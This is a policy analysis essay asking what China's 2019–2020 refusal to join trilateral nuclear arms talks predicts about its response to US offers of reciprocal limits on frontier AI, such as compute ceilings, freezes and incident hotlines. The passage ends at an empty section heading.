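# What China's Refusal of Trilateral Nuclear Talks Predicts About Its Response to US Offers on AI Limits

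## The American offer and China's refusal, 2019–2020

Between April 2019 and the end of 2020, President Donald Trump's administration tried to bring China into nuclear arms control negotiations with the United States and Russia. China repeatedly and publicly refused, saying its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. The effort ended in February 2021, when Washington and Moscow extended their existing treaty without Beijing.

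Some analysts now cite the episode in the debate over whether the United States and China could agree to restrain frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The proposed restraint is usually a reciprocal limit, which one state accepts on condition that the other accepts a matching one. These analysts argue that a country that refused even to discuss nuclear limits is unlikely to accept American-designed limits on AI. How far the refusal supports that forecast depends on why China refused. Beijing may dislike arms control in general, or only limits that would keep it weaker than its rivals, or it may have objected to the terms and manner of this offer. Nuclear weapons may also differ so much from AI that the case has little bearing either way. Weighing these possibilities requires a fairly exact account of what Washington proposed and what China rejected.

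### New START and the weapons outside it

The United States and Russia signed the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, in 2010. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Putin Invites U.S. to Extend New START*). Deployed warheads are those mounted on missiles or kept at bomber bases. The treaty also let each country inspect the other's sites at short notice to verify that it was keeping the agreement. New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but the two presidents could extend it by up to five years by agreement alone.

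The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or Russia's many shorter-range nuclear weapons, and it did not include China. That spring, the Arms Control Association (2019), a Washington group that campaigns for arms control agreements, pointed out that China had never joined any agreement limiting the number or types of its nuclear weapons.

### The first calls, spring to winter 2019

Trump raised the idea of a three-way deal on 4 April 2019, in an Oval Office meeting with Chinese Vice-Premier Liu He, who was there for trade talks. He said the three countries were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on weapons and could agree to stop. When he asked Liu for his view, Liu called it a good idea, according to The Jerusalem Post. On 25 April, a White House official told reporters that the president wanted an agreement with Russia and China covering "all the weapons, all the warheads, all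 the missiles", as quoted in *U.S. Seeks Broader Nuclear Arms Pact* (Reif and Taheran, 2019). In a news digest from the Washington think tank CSIS, an official described the aim for China as a pact "limiting or verifying" its capabilities. Limiting and verifying are quite different requests, and this ambiguity turned out to be typical of the US offer.

On 3 May Trump told reporters that he had spoken to the Chinese and that they very much wanted to be part of the deal. If he had Liu's remark in mind, it was thin evidence, a trade negotiator being agreeable to his host. The Chinese Foreign Ministry contradicted him on 6 May. China would not take part in "any negotiation for a trilateral nuclear disarmament agreement", said its spokesman Geng Shuang, in remarks that CNN (2019) reported. The same exchange recurred in the autumn. Trump said on 4 November that he was talking to both countries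 about nuclear weapons, and Geng replied the next day that the precondition for a trilateral treaty did not exist, according to CGTN's *China says it's not joining a trilateral arms control treaty* (2019). (CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster.)

In December the United States also proposed talks with China alone. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state for international security and nonproliferation, invited China to a dialogue on nuclear risk reduction and arms control. He announced the invitation on 20 December, but the wording of his bureau's statement, carried by the news agency Trend, indicates that it was made on the 19th.

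China at first neither accepted nor rejected the US invitation to bilateral talks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russia Talks to Begin Soon, U.S. Says* recorded that Fu Cong, the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said in London on 12 February 2020 that an answer would come "soon". On 6 March a ministry spokesman again ruled out trilateral talks but said China was "always open" to bilateral exchange on strategic security. Reif and Bugos (2020) noted in *Trump Still Wants Multilateral Arms Control* that Ford still had no reply, and by the summer they were listing bilateral talks among the things China had repeatedly refused. China thus said it was open to bilateral dialogue but did not take up the invitation, and an objection to the trilateral format alone does not explain why the invitation went unanswered for so long.

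### What Washington asked for and what it left open

The campaign got a full-time leader in April 2020, when Trump named Marshall Billingslea his special envoy for arms control. Billingslea had spent the previous three years at the Treasury Department, working on financial pressure against foreign governments. He laid out the American position on 21 May at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. *Special Presidential Envoy Marshall Billingslea on the Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (Morrison, 2020) is the transcript of that event.

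Billingslea asked for a successor to New START that would cover every nuclear warhead, including those that no treaty then limited, have stronger verification, and include China. He also wanted China to "reverse its destabilizing nuclear buildup" and to meet the United States both bilaterally and together with Russia. He cited as a legal basis the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and obliges its members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race. He believed China was shirking that duty.

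The United States demanded a negotiation and gave some indication of its scope, but it did not set out terms. No American official said what numerical limit a three-way treaty would place on China, or whether the limit would be the same for all three countries. Ford said in December 2019 that the president had directed officials to pursue "a trilateral cap on the arsenals". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said on 10 December that talks with China would not necessarily mean capping any country at any particular level, and that the aim was a set of conditions for global stability. After hearing the Americans out, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov thought they wanted to discuss transparency and rules of behaviour more than reductions. These statements, which Reif and Bugos set side by side, are hard to reconcile.

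Trump promised a "bold new trilateral arms control initiative" on 5 March 2020. *No Progress Toward Extending New START* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reported that summer that the administration had still produced no concrete proposal for China and had not said what it would concede in return. Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov also complained on 10 July that Washington had put nothing on paper about a multilateral format.

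Nobody told China what cap was on offer, and the strength of its reasons to refuse depends on that. The cap could have been equal for all three countries and set near American and Russian levels. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* quotes Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, who noted in June 2020 the irony that such a treaty would have to authorise China to build "dramatically more" nuclear weapons than it was thought to have. If the cap had instead held each country at its existing level, China would have signed up to permanent inferiority. China could have had good reasons to refuse the second treaty, but much weaker ones to refuse the first.

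Billingslea was as vague about what China would gain as he was about the limits. Tim Morrison, who was hosting the Hudson event, asked him what the United States had that China wanted. Billingslea answered that he was less interested in what China wants than in "what China needs to do". He then offered recognition, saying that China wished to be seen as a great power and that sitting down with the two first-tier nuclear forces would show that it was one. He was ready to talk about missile defense, which both Moscow and Beijing regard as a threat to their ability to retaliate, but did not foresee any limits on American systems. *U.S., Russia to Meet on Arms Control* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that his State Department predecessor, Andrea Thompson, had said a week earlier that China had "no incentive" to come to the table. In October, Fu Cong answered the great-power argument by saying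 that China had watched the two superpowers build some 30,000 warheads each during the Cold War and did not aspire to join them.

### The empty seats in Vienna

On 8 June, Billingslea invited China to the next round of US-Russian talks, due in Vienna two weeks later. China refused the next day, when Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that it had "no intention of participating" and that this position was very clear.

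When the talks opened on 22 June, the American delegation had set places for China anyway, with small Chinese flags in front of the empty chairs. Billingslea posted a photograph and called China a no-show. Fu Cong replied online that it was an odd scene and wondered how low the Americans could go. The next day another spokesman, Zhao Lijian, called the display unserious and unprofessional, and pointed out that the flags' design was wrong. According to The Washington Times (2020), the Americans also gave the Russians a classified briefing on China's nuclear build-up at the meeting.

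Washington had counted on Moscow to bring Beijing into the talks, as Billingslea said in May, but Russia declined. Its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said two days before the Vienna meeting that China should decide for itself whether the talks would benefit it, and that if China joined, Britain and France should join too. Billingslea dismissed the second point, saying that the Chinese build-up was a much greater threat than the British and French arsenals.

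### "The next day": Fu Cong's reply of 8 July

Fu Cong gave the fullest statement of the Chinese position up to then at a press briefing in Beijing on 8 July 2020. He said China had no interest in joining because the American arsenal was about 20 times the size of its own. He also called the invitation a ploy, a charge about how the offer was made. In a remark that newspapers around the world picked up, he said that if Washington agreed to shrink its arsenal to match China's, Beijing "would be happy to participate the next day". He immediately added that everyone knew this would not happen, according to Reuters' *China ‘happy’ to join nuclear talks if US cuts arsenal*.

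US officials chose to interpret this as an opening. Billingslea spoke of "positive indications" that same day, according to Sputnik's *US Beginning to See Positive Evolution in China's Position on Arms Control* (2020). On 9 July State Department spokeswoman Morgan Ortagus welcomed "China's commitment to engage in arms control negotiations" and said that Billingslea would invite Chinese officials to Vienna. Zhao Lijian rejected this on 10 July, saying that the American statement reminded him of a Chinese idiom about a bright person who plays dumb, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 10, 2020*.

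Zhao seems to have had the stronger argument in this exchange. Fu had made Chinese participation depend on a condition he himself called impossible, which commits China to nothing, and a ministry spokesman had offered much the same package in March. But the two officials set somewhat different conditions. Fu wanted American numbers to fall to China's level. Zhao asked the United States to extend New START and then "further drastically reduce" its stockpile, by an amount he did not specify, which he said would create conditions for other nuclear powers to join multilateral disarmament talks. Parity is a much stricter condition than a drastic cut, and it is unclear from the public statements which one Beijing meant.

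### Was it 20 to 1?

People in this debate use three different counts of nuclear weapons, and comparisons that mix them are meaningless. The smallest count is deployed warheads, which New START limited. The next is the stockpile, which includes all warheads available to the military, whether deployed or in storage. The largest is the total inventory, which adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

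Fu's 20 to 1 ratio is consistent with estimates of total inventories. The Arms Control Association gave the United States and Russia about 6,000 warheads each, including retired ones, and China roughly 300, which is a ratio of 20 to 1. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put China at about 320 in 2020, which lowers the ratio to just under 19 to 1. CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks* cited the SIPRI figure when it reported Fu's briefing.

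That count is also the most favorable to his case, because it includes retired warheads, which threaten nobody. The ratio falls if only usable weapons are counted, but it cannot fall very far. In 2019 the United States had roughly 1,400 warheads deployed under New START's counting rules, more than four times SIPRI's estimate of the whole Chinese arsenal, and it had more in storage.

The Chinese figure is less certain than the American one. China does not publish the size of its arsenal, and Fu would not confirm any estimate. In October he instead quoted the US Defense Department's estimate in the low 200s, which would make the ratio nearly 30 to 1. The Washington Times reported that American intelligence estimates ranged from around 200 to as many as 1,000. Even at 1,000, the American inventory would have been six times as large. Trump also acknowledged the disparity on 30 July, when he called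 China "a much lesser nuclear power" than Russia and suggested dealing with Moscow first. The gap was large on all of these estimates, however much or little it influenced China's decision to refuse.

### What "never" covered

Geng Shuang, formerly a Foreign Ministry spokesman, was by then China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations. On 12 October 2020 he told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that it was "unfair, unreasonable and infeasible" to expect China to join a trilateral negotiation, given the gap in arsenals. He said China "will never participate in such a negotiation" and would never accept coercion or blackmail. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks* (2020) quotes the passage at length, and CGTN's *China will "never" be part of arms control talks* (2020) confirms the date and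 forum.

"Never" is stronger than anything the ministry had said before. In August the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Cui Tiankai, had said only that it was "not yet the right time". But "never" applied to "such a negotiation", and three days after Geng's speech Fu Cong was again describing conditions under which China would join. In an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which the ministry released as *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020), he said China would be happy to take part if the United States cut its arsenal to a comparable level, though he did not expect that in his lifetime. Together, the two statements rule out joining the negotiation Washington wanted until the gap between the arsenals closes, but they don't rule out ever accepting limits on Chinese weapons.

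The interview is also the best single source on what China said it would still do. Fu pointed first to the P5 process, a standing consultation among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, which are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. He said China had helped to revive the process and wanted to widen it from nuclear doctrine to missile defense, outer space and nuclear risk reduction. He said China was also active in the United Nations and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. China was open to dialogue with the United States alone on strategic stability, risk reduction, missile defense and no first use, he said, if it was based on equality and mutual respect. No first use, China's declared policy since 1964, is a pledge not to use nuclear weapons unless attacked with them.

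Every item on this list is a discussion, and none would have obliged China to cap its warheads or say how many it had. Fu claimed that China was the most transparent of the nuclear powers about its doctrine, but said that with a small force facing a large one it needed a "certain degree of ambiguity" about quantities, and that nobody could expect it to be open about both. China therefore refused both to join the trilateral negotiation and to disclose the figures that any numerical limit would have to start from. Its offer to talk in forums that limit nothing arguably committed it to very little, but this was still a narrower refusal than rejecting all contact. Proposals on AI could likewise involve talks, information or limits.

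### The freeze offered to Russia

In October 2020, four months before New START was due to expire and shortly before the American election, the United States changed its offer to Russia. It proposed extending the treaty for one year, together with a one-year freeze that would hold each side's total number of nuclear warheads, deployed or not, at its existing level.

President Vladimir Putin countered on 16 October with a one-year extension and no conditions, which National Security Adviser Robert O'Brien rejected the same day, according to RFE/RL. On 20 October the Russian Foreign Ministry then agreed to a political commitment to freeze warhead numbers for the year, but "only and exclusively" if the United States added no further conditions, according to Interfax's *Russia agrees to mutually freeze number of nuclear warheads with U.S*. Ortagus welcomed the move and said the United States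 was ready to meet at once to complete a "verifiable agreement", Isachenkov and Lee (2020) reported for the Associated Press.

As a further condition, the United States wanted the freeze to be verifiable, with the warheads counted and the count checked. Russia rejected any verification at that stage, particularly portal monitoring, in which inspectors watch what enters and leaves a weapons plant (Arms Control Association, 2020). The two sides had agreed on a freeze, but the deal stalled over verification.

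Joe Biden, who had promised during the campaign to seek an extension without conditions, took office on 20 January 2021. In early February he and Putin extended New START for the full five years. China was not a party to the treaty, and the proposals for a warhead freeze and a trilateral treaty ended with the change of administration. New START expired in February 2026.

The freeze proposal covered only the United States and Russia, whose arsenals were about the same size, so neither side would have fallen behind the other. A freeze between the United States and China would have locked in a US advantage of about 20 to 1.

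### Four offers on AI

The nuclear episode can yield forecasts about AI only if the AI proposal is specific, and "limits on AI" is as vague as "trilateral arms control" was. The four offers below are test cases with specified terms, not official US proposals, although real diplomacy has covered similar ground in some cases. Washington makes each offer to Beijing and would be bound by the same rule.

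- **An AI incident channel.** Each government agrees to warn the other quickly, over a direct line, about a dangerous accident or loss of control involving an AI system. This is a risk-reduction measure: it lowers the chance of accident or misreading without limiting what either side can build. Nuclear examples include the missile launch notifications and crisis hotline that the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* lists among later American suggestions to China.
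- **An exchange of model-testing practice.** Officials or government institutes tell each other how they test models for dangerous abilities. They share methods and need not hand over results or the models themselves. The nearest nuclear counterpart is the P5 dialogue on doctrine, which Fu welcomed.
- **An equal ceiling on training compute.** Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Both countries accept one maximum for it, and the offer leaves open how they would check compliance. An equal ceiling binds the side that is ahead first.
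- **An inspected freeze on frontier training.** Each country stops at the level it has already reached, and inspectors from the other side check the data centres.

An equal ceiling and a freeze would affect the two countries very differently. Suppose the largest American training run uses 10 units of compute and the largest Chinese run uses 4. An equal ceiling of 8 would require the United States to cut back but allow China to double. A ceiling of 10 would stop American growth and allow China to catch up. A freeze would hold the two countries at 10 and 4 for as long as it lasted. A country that refuses a freeze because of the gap might well accept an equal ceiling, while a country that objects to any limit on its capability would refuse both.

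The inspected freeze also combines two demands, that China accept a limit preserving the gap and that it admit foreign inspectors. Russia accepted a freeze in October 2020 but rejected the inspection, so a Chinese refusal of the fourth offer would not by itself show which demand Beijing objected to.

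## The view that China rejects arms control itself

On one reading of the 2020 refusal, Beijing would reject the equal ceiling as firmly as the freeze. Chinese leaders, on this reading, have long seen arms control as something strong states impose on weaker ones, so the wording of any particular offer makes little difference to them.

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a 2026 article by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the fullest case for applying this reading to AI. McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on US-Russian arms control in the first Trump administration and led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden.

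### McGuire's argument

McGuire accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from, say, a group that wants to build a biological weapon. He thinks Beijing ranks that interest well below its fear of falling further behind the United States. His reasons for expecting it to refuse limits are roughly these:

1. Leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages.
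2. They also hold that Soviet concessions in arms control talks weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline.
3. China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into their first agreements.
4. Beijing would regard any agreement to limit its AI capabilities as a form of arms control.
5. China is only about eight months behind the United States in AI and believes it can catch up.

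He therefore concludes that China is "extremely unlikely" to accept meaningful constraints on its ability to close the gap. He adds that nobody could verify such an agreement and that China would probably break it, given what he considers its poor record of keeping arms control commitments. He says Beijing has long wanted an AI dialogue, however, because it hopes to gain American technology from it, and he cites the 2024 round of talks, where Chinese diplomats complained about export controls on chips.

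In 2024 the US and Chinese governments agreed that a human, never an AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, which counts against McGuire's view. McGuire answers that nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because neither country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. The pledge also did not slow China's AI development, so it is weak evidence about agreements that would.

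A state with no opinion about arms control would still have a reason to refuse a limit that stopped it catching up, so the fifth step doesn't show that China's nuclear refusal reflects a settled outlook. Any evidence for that has to come from the first four steps.

### Where "struggle" comes from

McGuire gives no source for the word, but *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) uses nearly the same phrase when describing the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book that 35 scholars at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote for Chinese officers. Gregory Kulacki, who translated the book's nuclear passages for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, considered it more candid than official white papers because it was not written for foreigners (*The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy*, 2015).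 The book is a good source on Chinese military thinking, though it is now old.

The PLA scholars credit arms control with preserving strategic stability, helping to prevent nuclear war and saving money. They call it a trend that suits China's nuclear policy and deserves China's effort. In the second half of the passage, they write that nuclear states, especially the large ones, use arms control to protect their own superiority and weaken their opponents. They worry about timing. Because China's force is small and weak, they say, China must not act hastily while conditions are unripe or its opponents' motives are unclear. They recommend that China build itself up and "lay a firm foundation for future participation". This suggests that China expects to join later, on better terms.

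"Struggle" is also a more ordinary word in this book than it sounds in English. The excerpts in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015) include China's "nuclear struggle" and "future military struggle". The PLA scholars also apply the word to arms control between Washington and Moscow, which signed treaties with each other for decades while engaged in this kind of struggle.

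The Chinese arms control scholar Wu Riqiang, now at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the same point at length in his history of those negotiations, *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*. He writes that one purpose of arms control is to limit the opponent's power and steer the contest towards fields where one's own side is strong. His main example is the long American effort to restrict the Soviet Union's heavy land-based missiles. He also recounts how Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, added on-site inspection to proposals he wanted Moscow to reject, knowing that it would. Wu still credits the treaties with keeping the world broadly stable, and thinks China should learn from them. A government can therefore believe that arms control is a contest and still take part, so that belief, McGuire's first step, does not by itself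 lead to refusal.

Chinese suspicion of arms control is old and widespread, which is better evidence for a settled outlook. In 1974 Deng Xiaoping, later China's paramount leader, told the UN General Assembly that superpower arms limitation was a sham. CCP Watch (2019) recalled the speech in a commentary two weeks before Trump first proposed the trilateral deal. The commentary also suggested that worry about an arms race might bring China into future talks, but it did not bring China into the trilateral ones. In *Hardening Chinese Realpolitik in the 21st Century*, the academic article behind their essay, Hiim and Trøan (2021) reviewed a decade of Chinese expert writing. They found deep scepticism even in the Obama years, when the prospects for arms control looked much better, and more of it under Trump.

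The attitude has also carried over to cyberspace. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order?* quotes Major General Ye Zheng, an influential PLA theorist, calling the writing of rules for cyberspace a "strategic game and security struggle".

China's coolness towards risk-reduction measures is probably the strongest evidence for this view. A government that objected only to unequal limits should have little objection to a hotline or launch notifications. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, acknowledges that Beijing has been persistently reluctant to adopt even these measures. He attributes this to a Chinese tradition that puts building capability and keeping it secret ahead of reassuring others.

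But Wu thinks the tradition can change. In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu (2025) traces it to China's position as the weaker party and says that China's growing arsenal puts the tradition under strain. Views within the PLA also differ. Ge Jun, a PLA officer and researcher, has argued for confidence-building measures with the United States in a text translated by CSIS. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that changing politics under Xi Jinping had made China's nuclear policy less coherent. If so, a military textbook from 2013 may not reliably predict what Xi will decide about AI.

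### Two lessons from the Cold War

The claim about Soviet concessions has much less support. McGuire again cites nobody, and none of the 21 passages in the translated excerpts mentions such concessions. The support is indirect: Chinese government think tanks studied the Soviet collapse and blamed Mikhail Gorbachev heavily, according to The Japan Times (2018), and Gorbachev was the Soviet leader who conceded most. The Soviet Union had walked out of missile talks in 1983. Under Gorbachev, as Wu recounts, it dropped its demand to include British and French missiles and then agreed to destroy all its own medium-range missiles. An official who thinks Gorbachev was too soft could easily believe these concessions contributed to the collapse. But the same article lists a costly, unwinnable arms race with the United States among the Soviet mistakes, and a government that accepted that lesson would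 have a reason to want limits.

McGuire's argument from the Cuban Missile Crisis is more interesting, though it needs amending. He points out that US-Russian nuclear negotiations had achieved nothing substantial before the crisis. Nine months later, the two countries had signed a hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all but underground nuclear tests. He says Chinese leaders have no similar experience to draw on.

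China does have experience of nuclear danger. Wu lists American nuclear threats during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan in the 1950s, and a Soviet threat during the border fighting of 1969. Each time, China was the target of a far stronger power, and in January 1955 it decided that it needed its own bomb. While Washington and Moscow had come to fear a war that neither intended, China learned to fear being defenceless, which gave it a reason to arm.

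The 1963 test ban reinforced that lesson. McGuire attributes the treaty to a new sense of responsibility, but China was a year away from its first nuclear test and saw the treaty as an attempt to stop it. The Chinese government's 1964 statement, quoted in Rust's *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (2025), called the treaty a "big fraud". McGuire is therefore right that the two sides came out of the early nuclear age with different instincts, even if his explanation is wrong.

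The Cuban Missile Crisis also took a long time to produce limits on weapons. Wu dates the first substantive limits to 1972, when the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first strategic arms agreement, and he describes the years before as an unconstrained arms race. If AI had a similar crisis, this precedent would suggest a hotline within a year and a cap on AI capability after perhaps a decade.

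### Would Beijing treat an AI limit as arms control?

This view is probably right, at least in part. In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office issued a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, with a chapter on security governance in "emerging fields". The preface, which China Daily carried, lists AI, outer space and cyberspace among these fields. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compared the white paper with its 1995 and 2005 predecessors and found the wider range of subjects the most striking change. It also noted that the new paper blames "a certain country", meaning the United States, for the decay of arms control.

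This supports McGuire's fourth step better than it supports his conclusion. The chapter title refers to "leading" the governance of these fields, and a government that hopes to lead has not rejected rules as such, though it may want only rules that help it. In a reading of the white paper published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), Beijing's main concern is to equalise deterrence with the United States, and arms control is a considerably lower priority.

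### A shared premise and the opposite forecast

In July 2026 two other American opponents of AI limits, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), predicted that China would agree to them. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, they wrote that China has a "strong preference" for arms control on AI. They argued that Beijing intends to cheat, knowing that American companies will obey the law while the Communist Party makes sure Chinese companies don't have to. They also argued that because China is behind, it gains from anything that slows the leader down.

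Their evidence of cheating is mostly about other countries (Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War), though it also includes China's conduct under trade agreements. They also treat China's 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation as an attempt to write rules in its own favour. They note that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing that passage, but the two reasons come from a different section. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* gives a closer precedent for signing and cheating, the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ weapons programmes in history.

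McGuire, Dodge and Hochberg all think that Beijing judges any agreement by what it does for China's position against the United States, that China is behind and trying to catch up, and that it would probably not keep its word. All three recommend tighter export controls. But McGuire expects China to refuse limits, while Dodge and Hochberg expect it to welcome them.

A refusal would therefore be evidence for McGuire and against Dodge and Hochberg. It would do little to test the premise they share, since a China that looks only to its own advantage might refuse limits to avoid constraints or accept them to constrain its rival. If commentators can choose between these explanations after Beijing answers, no answer can prove them wrong.

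China's refusal of trilateral talks is a problem for Dodge and Hochberg's argument. China was much further behind in nuclear weapons in 2020 than it is in AI, so if it is a habitual cheat, it should have been eager to join. Their own institute, the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), had argued a year earlier that China was unlikely to give up its ambitions by agreeing to negotiate nuclear limits.

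The two forecasts can be reconciled. Inspectors can look for missiles and warheads, but Dodge and Hochberg believe that nobody can verify limits on AI, because the same model drafts legal briefs and phishing emails, with nothing visible to inspect. A country that intended to cheat would avoid an agreement if inspectors might catch it, but would sign one that nobody could verify. That would explain why China would refuse nuclear talks yet accept limits on AI.

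It also exposes a gap in McGuire's argument. He too says that an AI agreement would be impossible to verify, and he says that China does not at present fear American reprisals for breaking one. If so, Beijing could sign, ignore the terms and benefit as the Americans slowed down. China's being behind cannot fully explain a refusal, because a limit it ignored would not stop it catching up. McGuire needs the suspicion he describes in his first four steps to be strong enough that Beijing would turn down even a deal it could break with little risk of reprisal. This is possible, but the PLA text he seems to rely on does not show suspicion that strong.

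### Would a wider American lead help?

McGuire proposes "maximum pressure", which means closing the loopholes through which Chinese firms buy, rent or smuggle American chips. By his figures, China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so strict controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. McGuire argues that if Beijing saw the gap growing quickly and felt that American AI put it in serious danger, it would want a deal that restrained the United States even modestly. It would also be more likely to comply, for fear that the United States would use its superior models to catch it cheating.

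This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a settled outlook. If Chinese leaders reject arms control on principle, a larger gap should not change their minds. McGuire seems to believe that it would, and so that they are bargaining like anyone else. He attributes China's unwillingness to "structural conditions", which Washington can alter.

The trilateral campaign was a rough trial of the idea, and it failed. The American nuclear inventory was about 20 times China's in 2020, and Hiim and Trøan recall that Billingslea also threatened to "spend the adversary into oblivion" if it came to an arms race. China still refused to join the talks. Wu puts its stockpile at about 260 warheads in 2015. It had reached about 600 by 2025, and *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng 2026) gives about 620 for November 2026. The growth may have had causes other than American pressure,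 but the pressure did not prevent it.

Several people who study Chinese thinking would have expected this. Hiim and Trøan warn that pressure can backfire because Chinese leaders find it politically hard to give way. Wu says pressure confirms the belief that arms control is a political weapon. He also says Chinese strategists will take an interest in reducing shared risks only once they trust their forces to survive a first strike. The PLA scholars made a similar point to their own officers in 2013, when they wrote that China should grow stronger before it negotiates. This makes it harder to discount Wu's advice that Washington show restraint, even though Beijing would also like to hear it. The scholars' book offers the best support for McGuire's talk of "struggle", but this point in it counts against his remedy.

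McGuire does not discuss the 2020 campaign, but he could reasonably reply that a 20-to-1 disadvantage may not have felt like much of a threat to China. According to Kulacki, the PLA scholars believed that China's small force met the "basic" requirements of deterrence, and that the destructiveness of nuclear weapons deters an enemy whatever the balance of numbers. Once a country can retaliate, the thousandth enemy warhead is not much worse than the five-hundredth. With AI, there may be no point at which a country has enough. A rival two years ahead could use its lead every day, in hacking or intelligence work, without starting a war. Billingslea also foresaw no limits on American missile defense, which Chinese strategists fear most, whereas McGuire imagines a deal that constrains the United States in some way.

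The reply makes 2020 a weaker test, but it doesn't show that fear would produce agreement. China's history suggests it wouldn't. Nuclear threats in the 1950s led China to build a bomb. When the PLA scholars worried about American missile defense, they proposed improving China's ability to penetrate it. McGuire's plan works only if China feels threatened and also despairs of catching up, and he offers no evidence about how Beijing behaves in that position.

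The best precedent for McGuire is Soviet. After NATO began deploying medium-range missiles in West Germany at the end of 1983, Moscow first walked out of talks, then agreed four years later, under Gorbachev, to scrap its own. But if McGuire's second step is right, and Chinese strategists think such concessions helped to ruin the Soviet Union, they are very unlikely to make similar ones.

The theory may also be impossible to disprove, since its supporters can respond to any refusal by saying that the American lead was still too small. McGuire at least gives a figure that outsiders can check. If the lead grew to eighteen to twenty-four months and Beijing still refused every limit, he would have to explain why.

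### Predictions for the four offers

Neither article goes through these particular offers, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Offer | McGuire | Dodge and Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Accepts, with little commitment to using it | Accepts |
| Exchange of model-testing practice | Accepts, and presses for technology and looser export controls | Accepts, to learn what it can |
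| Equal ceiling on training compute | Refuses | Accepts, then cheats |
| Inspected freeze on frontier training | Refuses | Accepts only if it expects to fool the inspectors |

McGuire's forecast for the incident channel is the least certain. His point about the Cuban Missile Crisis suggests that Beijing sees little value in a hotline, but his claim that it wants dialogue for the sake of technology suggests that it would agree to one. A stricter version of this view, in which China dislikes even measures that impose no limits, would predict delay or refusal.

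The equal ceiling is the most revealing of the four because, if set at the present American level, it would let China catch up. Beijing could not then refuse it out of a wish to close the gap, so a refusal would have to come from distrust of arms control or of the Americans. If China accepted the ceiling and kept to it, the claim that it rejects arms control itself would be very hard to defend.

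## The view that a weaker power rejects limits that keep it weaker

A government that is far behind its rivals can refuse a limit without objecting to arms control, because an agreement that holds everyone in place would keep it behind. On this reading, almost any state in China's position would have refused trilateral talks in 2020, so the refusal is evidence about the size of the gap and only weak evidence about how Beijing regards arms control in general. If this is right, China would reject AI limits that preserved the American lead but might accept limits that let it catch up.

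Britain and France help test this view because they also have small arsenals, but the PLA textbook's idea of "struggle" can't explain their choices. According to *From declaration to feasibility*, a November 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, both have been reluctant to enter arms control talks outside the P5 process, mainly because their arsenals are comparatively small. The comparison is imperfect because Russia was the one that wanted them to join, and they may not have wanted to oblige it. Still, two of Washington's closest allies took much the same position as China for much the same reason.

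The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a conversation in which the American author mentioned a US intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. His Chinese contact replied that even with 600 weapons, all of them deployed, China would have thousands fewer than either the United States or Russia.

China's small arsenal also let it benefit from treaties between other countries. In *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China* (2020), Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that China had gained from US-Russian limits without contributing to them. He thought this could not last, since Russia had complained as early as the mid-2000s that a treaty restricting its missiles left China free to build them. But the arrangement outlasted the campaign for trilateral talks, since Washington and Moscow extended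 New START without China.

In nuclear arms control, a US agreement with Russia would limit the United States whether or not China took part. AI has no second leader that could make such an agreement, so if China refused a limit on training, the United States might well face no limit. China would therefore give up more by refusing than it did in 2020, at least if it expects the United States to stay ahead.

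### The arithmetic of four nuclear limits

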